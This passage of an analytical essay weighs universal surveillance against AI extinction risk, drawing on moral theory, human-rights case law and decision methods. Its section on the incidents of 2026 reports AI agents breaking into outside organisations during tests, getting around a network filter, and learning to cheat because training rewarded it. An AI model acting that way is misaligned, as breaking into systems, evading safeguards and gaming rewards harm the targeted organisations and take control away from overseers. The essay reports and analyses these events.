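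If people have a right not to be watched without grounds for suspicion, Bostrom's tags would violate the right of about eight billion people. The violation would also be certain, unlike the catastrophe, and moral constraints seem weaker when an act only might violate them. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, argues that it would be very implausible to refuse to save many lives solely because of a 1% chance of violating a constraint. He guesses that someone who knowingly violates a constraint sets their will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life, while someone who takes a small risk does not. A government that made everyone wear a tag would knowingly violate any such right, so it couldn't use this defense.

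Few people think privacy is an absolute right, since almost everyone accepts that police with a warrant may search a murder suspect's house. Threshold deontology is the view that rights hold until respecting them would have bad enough consequences. Cook calls this view moderate deontology and defends it against the charge that it isn't really deontological. He stresses that constraints still come first. The threshold for watching people is presumably much lower than for killing them.

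### Does the threshold apply to the loss or to the chance of it?

Threshold deontologists usually discuss cases in which disaster is certain unless somebody acts. When disaster is only possible, they have to say what must cross the threshold. Suppose that a government may put everyone under surveillance only to prevent the loss of at least ten million lives (an invented figure). The table shows three ways to apply this threshold, assuming that surveillance removes a tenth of the risk of extinction.

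| Risk of extinction | Possible loss | Loss × risk | Loss × risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 billion: privacy yields | 820 million: privacy yields | 82 million: privacy yields |
| 1% | 8.2 billion: privacy yields | 82 million: privacy yields | 8.2 million: privacy holds |
| One in a million | 8.2 billion: privacy yields | 8,200: privacy holds | 820: privacy holds |

If only the size of the possible loss counts, rights protect almost nobody, because someone can always describe a way in which everyone might die. Multiplying the loss by the whole risk avoids this, but it counts risk that surveillance can't reduce. Multiplying the loss by the reduction in risk is the most sensible of the three. However, it still treats the right as something a large enough benefit can outweigh, and a government that revised its forecast from 1% to 1.3% would suddenly be free to watch everyone. Wonnell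 (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, questions whether mathematical thresholds are the right way to think about the limits of rights, since our moral judgments change in jumps and we want to follow rules.

Like probability discounting, this threshold has a version of the partition problem. Twenty years of surveillance that saved 16.4 million expected lives would meet the threshold, but a single year at the same rate would save only 820,000 and fall short. A government that had to justify the programme one year at a time could therefore never start it, unless the threshold were lower for a single year.

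A society could instead require a minimum probability as well as a large loss before allowing mass surveillance. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) reports that American risk regulation widely uses low-probability cut-offs. A minimum of, say, 1 in 1,000 would stop officials from citing far-fetched disasters, but it would be as arbitrary as any other cut-off.

Surveillance also differs from the surgeon's case because the visitor dies for the benefit of other people, whereas the tags might save any of the people who wear them. It therefore makes sense to ask whether each person would have good reason to object.

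### What could each person reasonably object to?

According to contractualism, the theory most associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only to how a principle affects them, and many weak objections do not add up to a strong one. A doctor should therefore save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache.

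Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will suffer the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99.

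Frick prefers the second vaccine because we could tell every child, including the thousand or so who die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. This is ex ante contractualism, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualism compares how people end up. On that view, we should choose the first vaccine, because somebody is almost certain to die under the second, and that person's objection is stronger than any paralysed child's.

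To apply Frick's approach to the tags, suppose wearing one lowers the value of an ordinary life from 10 to 9.9. If the tags reduce everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, each person gains 0.01 and loses 0.1, so everyone has reason to object. If they reduce it by 2 percentage points, an ordinary person gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, a net gain of 0.1.

But some people lose much more from being watched. A dissident whose life falls from 10 to 9 would still be 0.8 worse off after counting the added safety. No ordinary person has as strong an objection to going without the tags, so the dissident's objection prevails, however many billions would benefit. Cost-benefit analysis would favor introducing the tags unless more than about one person in nine was in the dissident's position.

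Rüger thinks Frick's approach gives too little protection to people whose identity is unknown. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes who will either kill one, Zeta, or injure the other 25, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Under contractualism, we should save Zeta. But if we don't know which hostage is in the box he would shoot, each has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one killed. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain kills one hostage and 9.52 if he injures 25, so Frick's approach allows us to let him kill someone. Rüger can't see why hiding the victim's identity should matter.

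The same problem affects surveillance. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand might be in everybody's interest before anyone knew who would be flagged, yet it would ruin some people's lives. Officials could make the system easier to justify by not finding out who those people were likely to be.

### Can contractualism handle a danger that everyone shares?

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would lower each citizen's risk of death by only five in ten million, while each patient faces near-certain death without help. Ex ante contractualism therefore favours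 saving the patients.

Ex post contractualism leads to the same conclusion. If each citizen's risk were independent, as with many diseases, about 50 more people would die without the research. But in the AI disaster, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the philanthropist can be almost certain that the research will save no one. Curran emphasises that the citizens' claims are weak mainly because the research reduces the risk so little. They would be just as weak if the danger were 10% and the research reduced it by the same five in ten million. She allows, however, that people who face a very bad future might deserve some extra weight.

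This reasoning also seems to forbid sensible precautions. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing ten million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or treat one dying man. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism requires the government to treat the man. Curran admits that this conclusion is hard to accept, and offers two ways to avoid it.

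One approach is to judge a whole programme instead of each project. If about 6,000 cities each faced an independent 0.05% risk of a volcanic eruption, there would be a 95% chance of at least one eruption, so a government that protected all of them could reasonably expect to save lives. But humanity can go extinct only once, and it would take far too many projects, each reducing a tiny risk of extinction, to make success likely. Curran also concedes that a useless project could be added to a successful programme and share its justification. A government could likewise bundle universal surveillance with vaccines and safer laboratories, and defend the package by pointing to the lives the vaccines would save.

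The other response is to ask why the chance of saving anyone is low. A good evacuation plan for a volcano is unlikely to be needed in any given year, but it will save lives if the volcano erupts, and over a long enough period an eruption becomes likely. Many efforts to protect the distant future have a low chance of saving anyone because they might not work at all, and waiting longer doesn't remove that doubt. Surveillance seems closer to these efforts, given how little the bulk collection of telephone records achieved.

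Curran suggests there may be no consistent theory that both stops trivial benefits to many people from outweighing one person's life and lets us guard against catastrophes, and she does not conclude that contractualism is right. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that ex ante contractualism may not fit all our intuitions, but identifies considerations that any ethics of risk should include. If surveillance lowered everyone's risk of death by several percentage points, contractualists could not dismiss the benefit to each person as tiny. They would have to base their objection on the harm to the people it affected worst.

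### Can a state act on a danger its citizens dispute?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Philosophers call this principle public reason. A law against working on Sundays because God forbids it would violate the principle, since citizens of other faiths can reasonably reject that belief, but a law that gave workers a weekly day off for their health might be acceptable. John Rawls, the best-known defender of public reason, also let governments rely on scientific findings if these were not controversial. That would not cover estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, because they are clearly controversial.

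But the state must also justify doing nothing. Citizens can't protect themselves from an engineered virus, and the state forbids them to raid a laboratory they fear, so it owes them an explanation if it fails to protect them. If a policy had to wait until no reasonable person doubted the danger, a few well-informed sceptics could block almost any precaution.

European courts recognise that states have a duty to protect life. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived nearby, two years after experts had reported the danger. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. The ruling supports safety rules much better than it supports surveillance. Other experts could check the report by inspecting the tip, and ventilating the gas would not have taken away anyone's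 liberty.

Under public reason, governments should also treat the people who create a danger differently from everyone else. A company that builds a hazardous AI system exposes others to a risk they never agreed to, so it has a weak claim to be left alone until the danger is beyond dispute. A farmer who would have to wear a camera exposes nobody to such a risk, so the same disputed estimate might justify requiring the company to show that its system is safe without justifying any surveillance of the farmer.

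### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, a society would still have to decide how much freedom to give up for safety. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first published online in 2021), Cremer and Kemp, who both study existential risk, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has too much influence over such questions. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that humans will become something better than human, and a strong priority for the far future. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and utilitarians, who are one kind of consequentialist, would be fewer still.

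The group's values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's original definition, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would both be existential catastrophes. Most people would probably see an enormous difference between the two. A government that used this definition could restrict people's freedom in order to prevent a future that many of them would be happy to live in.

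Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be true. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from how bad extinction would be, and they want wider public deliberation about which risks are worth taking. Governments have not always started with such deliberation. According to New Humanist, neither Britain's nor America's AI safety institute was created by legislation, although both could only make recommendations.

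Democratic approval would make surveillance more legitimate, but it could not resolve every objection. After an attack, a frightened majority might vote for the tags and leave the dissident as badly off as before. Voters in one country also can't consent for foreigners, whom Bostrom's system would have to cover. People not yet born have no vote, though they could suffer from a failure to prevent extinction or from a tyranny that began before their birth.

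Cremer and Kemp warn of a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to security threats with draconian emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the worldwide use of emergency powers reached a record in 2020. They also cite the fall of the Roman and Weimar republics, where emergency rule became normal and then permanent. Since the threat of extinction could justify harsher measures than any earlier threat, they count the response to a risk as part of the risk.

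### How do courts weigh rights against dangers?

Courts in Europe and many other places use a proportionality test. The government must have a basis in law for interfering with a right, and the interference must pass four steps:

1. It pursues a legitimate aim, such as protecting lives.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well.
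4. Its benefits are large enough to justify the intrusion.

Mass surveillance may pass the third step even if it adds little to other measures, because it still achieves something they do not. Suppose rules for chips and laboratories would cut a 1% risk to 0.4%, and adding mass surveillance would cut it to 0.35%. At the fourth step, the government can count only the extra 0.05 percentage points, or 4.1 million expected lives, instead of the 82 million it might have claimed for the whole danger.

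The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed the fourth step as a formula, though judges rarely calculate like this. For each side, he multiplies the seriousness of the harm (1, 2 or 4), the reliability of the evidence for it (1, ½ or ¼) and the general importance of the right or interest at stake. If that general importance is equal on both sides, surveillance of everyone scores 4 × 1 = 4, because the harm is serious and certain. Extinction supported by weak evidence scores 4 × ¼ = 1, so the formula favours privacy. The formula accounts for doubt, but its scale of seriousness stops at 4, so extinction counts no more than any other serious harm. An advocate of surveillance could fairly ask for a longer scale.

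In *Klass v Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities secretly open mail and tap telephones. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law, largely because it required factual grounds for suspecting someone of a serious crime, limited each order to three months and provided for independent supervision. The judges said the law did not permit general or exploratory surveillance. They also warned that secret surveillance meant to defend democracy could destroy it, so governments could not adopt whatever measures they liked against spies and terrorists.

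The same court was more permissive in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), a case that followed Snowden's disclosures. British intelligence had been intercepting communications in bulk as they crossed the country's borders. The judges accepted that states may do this to discover unknown threats, but only with safeguards at every stage. They ruled against Britain because a minister, instead of an independent body, had authorised the interception, and because the controls on search terms were too weak.

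The European Union's Court of Justice addressed how serious a threat must be to justify surveillance more directly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). France and Belgium had required telecommunications companies to keep records of everyone's communications and locations, though not the content of messages. The court said governments could not routinely require this, even to fight serious crime. They could require it for a limited time if they faced a serious threat to national security that was "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body had to be able to review the decision.

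### Would a 1% risk over decades be enough?

A 1% risk of extinction over thirty years, or about 1 in 3,000 a year, amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That is certainly a legitimate reason for a government to act, but it is much less clear whether it would justify mass surveillance.

Under *Klass*, a small risk of catastrophe would not justify mass surveillance, because a general danger gives the police no grounds to suspect any particular person. *Big Brother Watch* did not require individual suspicion or set a minimum probability, so a government might cite a 1% risk as one of its reasons for intercepting foreign communications. But the judges thought the intrusion grew as officials moved from collecting messages to examining them. Cameras that recorded everyone at home, with software analysing every minute, would intrude far more from the start, and probably no safeguards would satisfy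 the judges.

The risk would also have trouble meeting the standard in *La Quadrature du Net*. In a 2022 case that arose from an Irish murder, the Court of Justice explained that a threat is "foreseeable" only if sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen, and distinguished such a threat from a general and permanent risk of serious disturbances or crime. A steady risk of 1 in 3,000 a year, based on disputed forecasts, looks more like that general risk. Evidence that a particular group was building a pathogen would be more concrete, even if the chance of success were lower.

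Time limits are weaker protection than they seem. In 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that terrorism and other threats met the European standard, and French governments have since ordered companies to keep the records for a year at a time, renewing the order when it expires. If a danger is expected to last for decades, a government could keep renewing a temporary measure for just as long.

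A government could also suspend some rights by declaring an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows this when the emergency "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Governments may suspend the right to privacy in this way, though never the ban on torture. The United Nations committee that oversees the covenant said in 2001 that such measures must be exceptional and temporary. A 1% risk lasting thirty years would hardly qualify, though a laboratory accident that had already released a lethal virus probably would. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so it isn't bound by these limits.

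Courts don't always require disaster to be close. After September 2001 Britain declared an emergency under a similar article of the European Convention on Human Rights and detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 most of the judges in Britain's highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory. The European Court agreed in 2009, adding that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before acting. Lord Hoffmann, one of the British judges, had disagreed that there was an emergency. He thought laws like the one that allowed the detention were a greater threat to the life of the nation than terrorism.

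Advocates of surveillance can fairly object that these standards suit dangers that give some warning. A 10% risk of extinction might not produce the concrete circumstances that judges look for until it was too late. But the standards apply to interference with rights, so governments can still fund research, inspect laboratories or regulate data centres long before an emergency, and only the most intrusive measures have to wait for stronger evidence.

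### The one per cent doctrine

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind called this the one per cent doctrine, and it is the best-known example of a government treating a small probability as a certainty.

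The immediate response was reasonable. The head of the CIA flew to Pakistan, and the Pakistani authorities detained and questioned the scientists. If a nuclear attack would have killed 100,000 people, a 1% chance of one meant 1,000 expected deaths, which easily justified questioning a few men against whom there was specific evidence.

Suskind argues that the doctrine went on to shape American policy much more widely, including the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The administration had warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and links to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a working partnership between the two. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and its aftermath. It is unclear how far the doctrine caused the invasion, because the administration had other motives and many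 officials believed the weapons existed.

Cheney's rule is much more extreme than multiplying probabilities by stakes. It treats a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths, as if all 100,000 were certain, and so permits a response up to a hundred times as harmful as expected value would allow. It also can't be applied consistently. There was surely at least a 1% chance that invading Iraq would lead to a disastrous civil war, which the rule would also treat as a certainty. Someone who used the rule to defend mass surveillance would likewise have to treat a 1% chance that surveillance leads to permanent tyranny as certain.

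The public never had a chance to judge whether a 1% risk justified war. In August 2002 Cheney told an audience of veterans that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Congress authorised the war less than seven weeks later. People might well have supported a war if they believed the danger was certain, but opposed it if they knew there was only a 1% chance that the danger was real.

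## What can be justified while the probability is disputed?

Governments prepare for many disasters whose probability nobody knows, and they can act on AI without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. They can choose policies that would be worth having at almost any level of risk, and delay stronger measures until particular evidence appears. If they do monitor anyone, they can design the system to be harder to abuse.

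### Policies that help even if the danger is small

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They develop this idea, which they call robustness, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A robust policy stays helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Bostrom's tags fail this test because, if the danger were negligible, eight billion people would be wearing surveillance cameras with little benefit.

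Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and skill, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers, requiring reports of accidents and helping defenders use AI
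- making AI widely available, through competition and openly released models

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies. The fourth would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they admit it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously and change course if necessary. Open model releases fit poorly with their own rule, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

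A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes the extraordinary measures it recommends avoiding. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Universal tags would meet the first two criteria, and introducing them by emergency decree would meet all three.

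The essay's main example of resilience is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies and governments paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and fixed software faster, rather than restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, the essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

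Governments have nonetheless neglected resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is partly because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. This is a serious practical weakness of resilience, since a policy that depends on a well-run government may never be carried out.

### Would these policies be enough?

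A policy can be useful at every level of risk and still be far too weak if the risk is high. Suppose resilience would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 0.1%, 0.09% would remain. If it is 10%, 9% would remain, or about 740 million expected deaths, and few people would consider the problem solved.

The AI Futures Project is a group that expects AI to advance very quickly. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat deep uncertainty about a danger as a reason to act as if there were no danger. The essay compares them with commentators who, in early 2020, called a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about. Waiting for certainty is harmful when a danger grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, they increase about 25-fold during a two-week delay.

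Covid supports the case for early preparation, but it is an imperfect comparison with loss of control over AI. Anyone could check the rising Covid case counts, and earlier pandemics showed what might follow. Nobody has a similar count for loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI to a few developers would raise the risk. If most software relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers could study the most advanced systems. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone stole a model or found a cheap way to train one.

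These are good arguments about hackers and terrorists, but they are weaker if a single runaway system could kill everyone. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of losing control of such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3% with three developers and 26% with thirty. So whether restriction raises or lowers the risk depends on what the danger is, and the two sides disagree about that too.

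People who dispute the probability may still agree on what to do first. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because a society facing an unusually dangerous technology cannot safely slow its defences.

### Choosing without a best guess

Robust decision-making, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, find the conditions in which the plan fails, and revise it until it performs tolerably under most of the assumptions.

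*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a RAND analysis helped when Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007. Nobody could say how likely a large attack was. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would then pay uninsured property owners. The guarantee saved taxpayers money across a wide range of values for both. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded the opposite because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing.

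One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan would have. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a rule for choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The table applies this rule to three policies in three possible worlds, using invented figures. Each figure is the total harm in percentage points of extinction risk, including the policy's own harms converted into that unit.

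| Policy | Little danger | 10% danger from plotters using AI | 10% danger from escaped AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Moderate safeguards | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Universal surveillance | 2 | 7 | 12 | 3.9 |

Surveillance is the best policy if the danger comes from plotters, but the worst in the other two worlds. Safeguards are never more than 1.1 points worse than the best policy, so they do best under the rule.

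Someone who maximises expected value might disagree. If they were 80% sure that the danger came from plotters and gave the other two worlds 10% each, surveillance would have an expected harm of 7.0 points and safeguards 7.3. A government that chooses safeguards accepts 0.3 points more expected harm on that forecast in return for protection if the forecast is wrong.

Robustness doesn't always favour mild policies. A fourth option could be an enforced slowdown of AI that does 3 points of harm itself but cuts either danger from 10% to 1%. Its total harm is 3 points in the first world and 4 in the others, and its largest regret is 3. The largest regret for safeguards rises to 4.1, because a much better option now exists, so the slowdown becomes the choice that minimises the largest regret. In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026)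 similarly finds that allowing for several rival models favours faster emissions cuts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would still exclude the slowdown, because the slowdown does harm if there is little danger. In effect, their rule rejects a policy if it would do harm under the most optimistic plausible estimate. That is a reasonable way to protect liberty, but it is much stricter than robust decision-making.

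Robust decision-making may also depend on probabilities more than it appears. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that measuring robustness by the share of scenarios in which a plan succeeds seems to treat the scenarios as equally likely. An analyst could then make surveillance look robust by adding hundreds of scenarios that include plotters. They think this problem may be solvable, but note that nobody has yet seen how well the method works over the long run. For AI, most of the models the method needs don't exist yet, though *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes building some.

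### Can governments wait for evidence?

Another RAND project shows how a plan can change as evidence arrives. A southern California water agency's plan missed its cost target in 120 of 200 simulated futures. RAND tested a version in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. This version began with the same steps but missed the target in about 30 futures.

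The equivalent for AI is the if-then commitment. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a developer promising to add stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Someone who thinks the condition will never be met gives up little by accepting the commitment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, apart from the cost of testing, such commitments need not slow development until the condition is met.

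But companies write their own conditions and can change them. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could object or demand a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped from the policy its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Some commitments are vague from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one company that promised to delay releasing risky systems but set no threshold for halting their development.

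A trigger is also useless if the evidence arrives too late for the response to work, and some responses need less warning than others. A company can stop a training run within hours, so even a short warning could be enough. Triggers therefore suit measures that are quick to start. They don't suit universal surveillance, which, as Bostrom recognises, is slow to set up.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

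The summer of 2026 was a partial test of how quickly AI companies discover break-ins by their own systems. On 11–13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. If these systems had been capable of causing a catastrophe, a delay of a week, let alone three months, could have been fatal.

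OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But on 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training. OpenAI then suspended the training of its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved a release planned for October.

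The American government was slower and asked for less. Officials and a senator opened investigations. At the end of September, about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that called for internal controls and outside auditors but could not be enforced in court. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

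So the warnings led the companies to act quickly, somewhat against their own interests, but produced very little that would bind them next time. This is modest evidence for triggers, because none of the incidents killed anyone, and a larger one might have led to stricter laws or to a panic.

People also drew different lessons from the same events. Breakthrough Journal argues that OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded it. It also argues that OpenAI had given them impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment with its usual safeguards switched off. On that reading, the remedy is better engineering. Others saw machines escaping human control. A trigger works best if everyone agrees in advance what counts as a warning and who has to respond, because afterwards each side can fit the incident to what it already believed.

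### Can monitoring be made less dangerous?

Some surveillance designs try to find dangerous activity without recording everybody's life. Structured transparency means arranging a check so that it reveals only what the inspector needs to know. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport can indicate that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone seeing what else is inside.

Engineers have built digital systems that check for a specific risk while revealing little else. In 2020 Apple and Google designed a Covid contact-tracing system in which phones exchanged random codes. If someone tested positive and shared their codes, other phones checked for matches on the device, so the authorities had no central list of who had met whom. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit organisation, screens DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences in encrypted form, so it never sees the order and the customer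 never sees the list. For AI, researchers have proposed ways for a company to prove that it kept a training run below a legal limit without revealing its code or data, but these are mostly still at the research stage.

This approach works best when inspectors know exactly what they are looking for. Bostrom's tags would have to detect any preparation for mass destruction, including kinds nobody has thought of, so software would have to interpret everything people did. The software could be designed to report very little to officials, but the cameras would still be there, and a later government could change what the software detected.

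Split authority makes such changes harder by requiring several people or institutions to agree. The internet's address system already uses it to protect the master key that guards against forged addresses. Seven people around the world hold parts of a backup, and any five of them are needed to restore it. If each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five were would be

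> 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,700. But if one ruler appointed all seven, they would hardly be independent, and the protection would mostly disappear.

An expiry date forces a government to justify its powers again. It can have real consequences, as when Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but it can also become a formality, as with France's repeated renewal of its data retention orders. Expiry dates also work better for legal powers than for equipment, because cameras would remain in place after the law expired.

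Independent auditors can find out whether a programme works. The oversight board's findings on America's telephone records programme helped the case for replacing it, but they came about eight years after a court first approved the programme, and only after Snowden had exposed it. For AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators lasting access, though so far the companies decide how much the evaluators may see.

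No country has combined all four safeguards in a system that watches its whole population, so no one knows whether a frightened government would keep them.

### Three measures compared

The table compares universal tags with two narrower measures, using illustrative judgements. Each risk is the chance that the danger a measure addresses causes extinction within ten years, and each measure is assumed to remove a tenth of that risk. At $1 million per life, that reduction is worth $820 million if the risk is one in a million, $820 billion if it is 0.1%, and $82 trillion if it is 10%.

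The tags cost $140 per person a year, as Bostrom supposes. The other two costs are invented: $1 billion a year for compute monitoring, roughly twice the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and $100 million a year for DNA screening.

| | Universal tags | Compute monitoring | DNA-synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $11.5 trillion, plus lost liberty | $10 billion | $1 billion |
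| Whom it watches | Everyone | Owners and large users of AI chips | Buyers of synthetic DNA |
| Reversibility | Poor, since a ruler could use the tags to stop their removal | Fairly good, though governments keep what they learned | Good |
| Risk of one in a million | Costs 14,000 times the benefit | Costs 12 times the benefit | Roughly breaks even |
| Risk of 0.1% | Costs 14 times the benefit | Worth 82 times its cost | Worth 820 times its cost |
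| Risk of 10% | Worth 7 times its cost if liberty counts for nothing, but not if each person needs $1,000 a year | Worth 8,200 times its cost | Worth 82,000 times its cost |
| If the danger is smaller than estimated | People lose their privacy for little, and the risk of tyranny remains | Companies bear some needless cost | Laboratories face some needless delay |
| If the danger is larger than estimated | Might stop more plotters, but not an escaped AI | Probably too weak alone, but inspectors are already in place | Probably too weak alone |

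The two narrower measures are justified whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%, so people who disagree about the risk within that range could still agree to adopt them. The tags are justified only if the probability is near the top of the range and people place a low value on liberty.

These results assume that each measure removes a tenth of the risk. Compute monitoring reduces the risk only if somebody can stop a dangerous training run, and screening has gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. But the narrow measures could be much less effective than assumed and still be worth their cost. If each measure removed only a thousandth of the risk, compute monitoring would be worth its cost at any risk above about 0.12%, while the tags would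 not be worth theirs even if extinction were certain without them.
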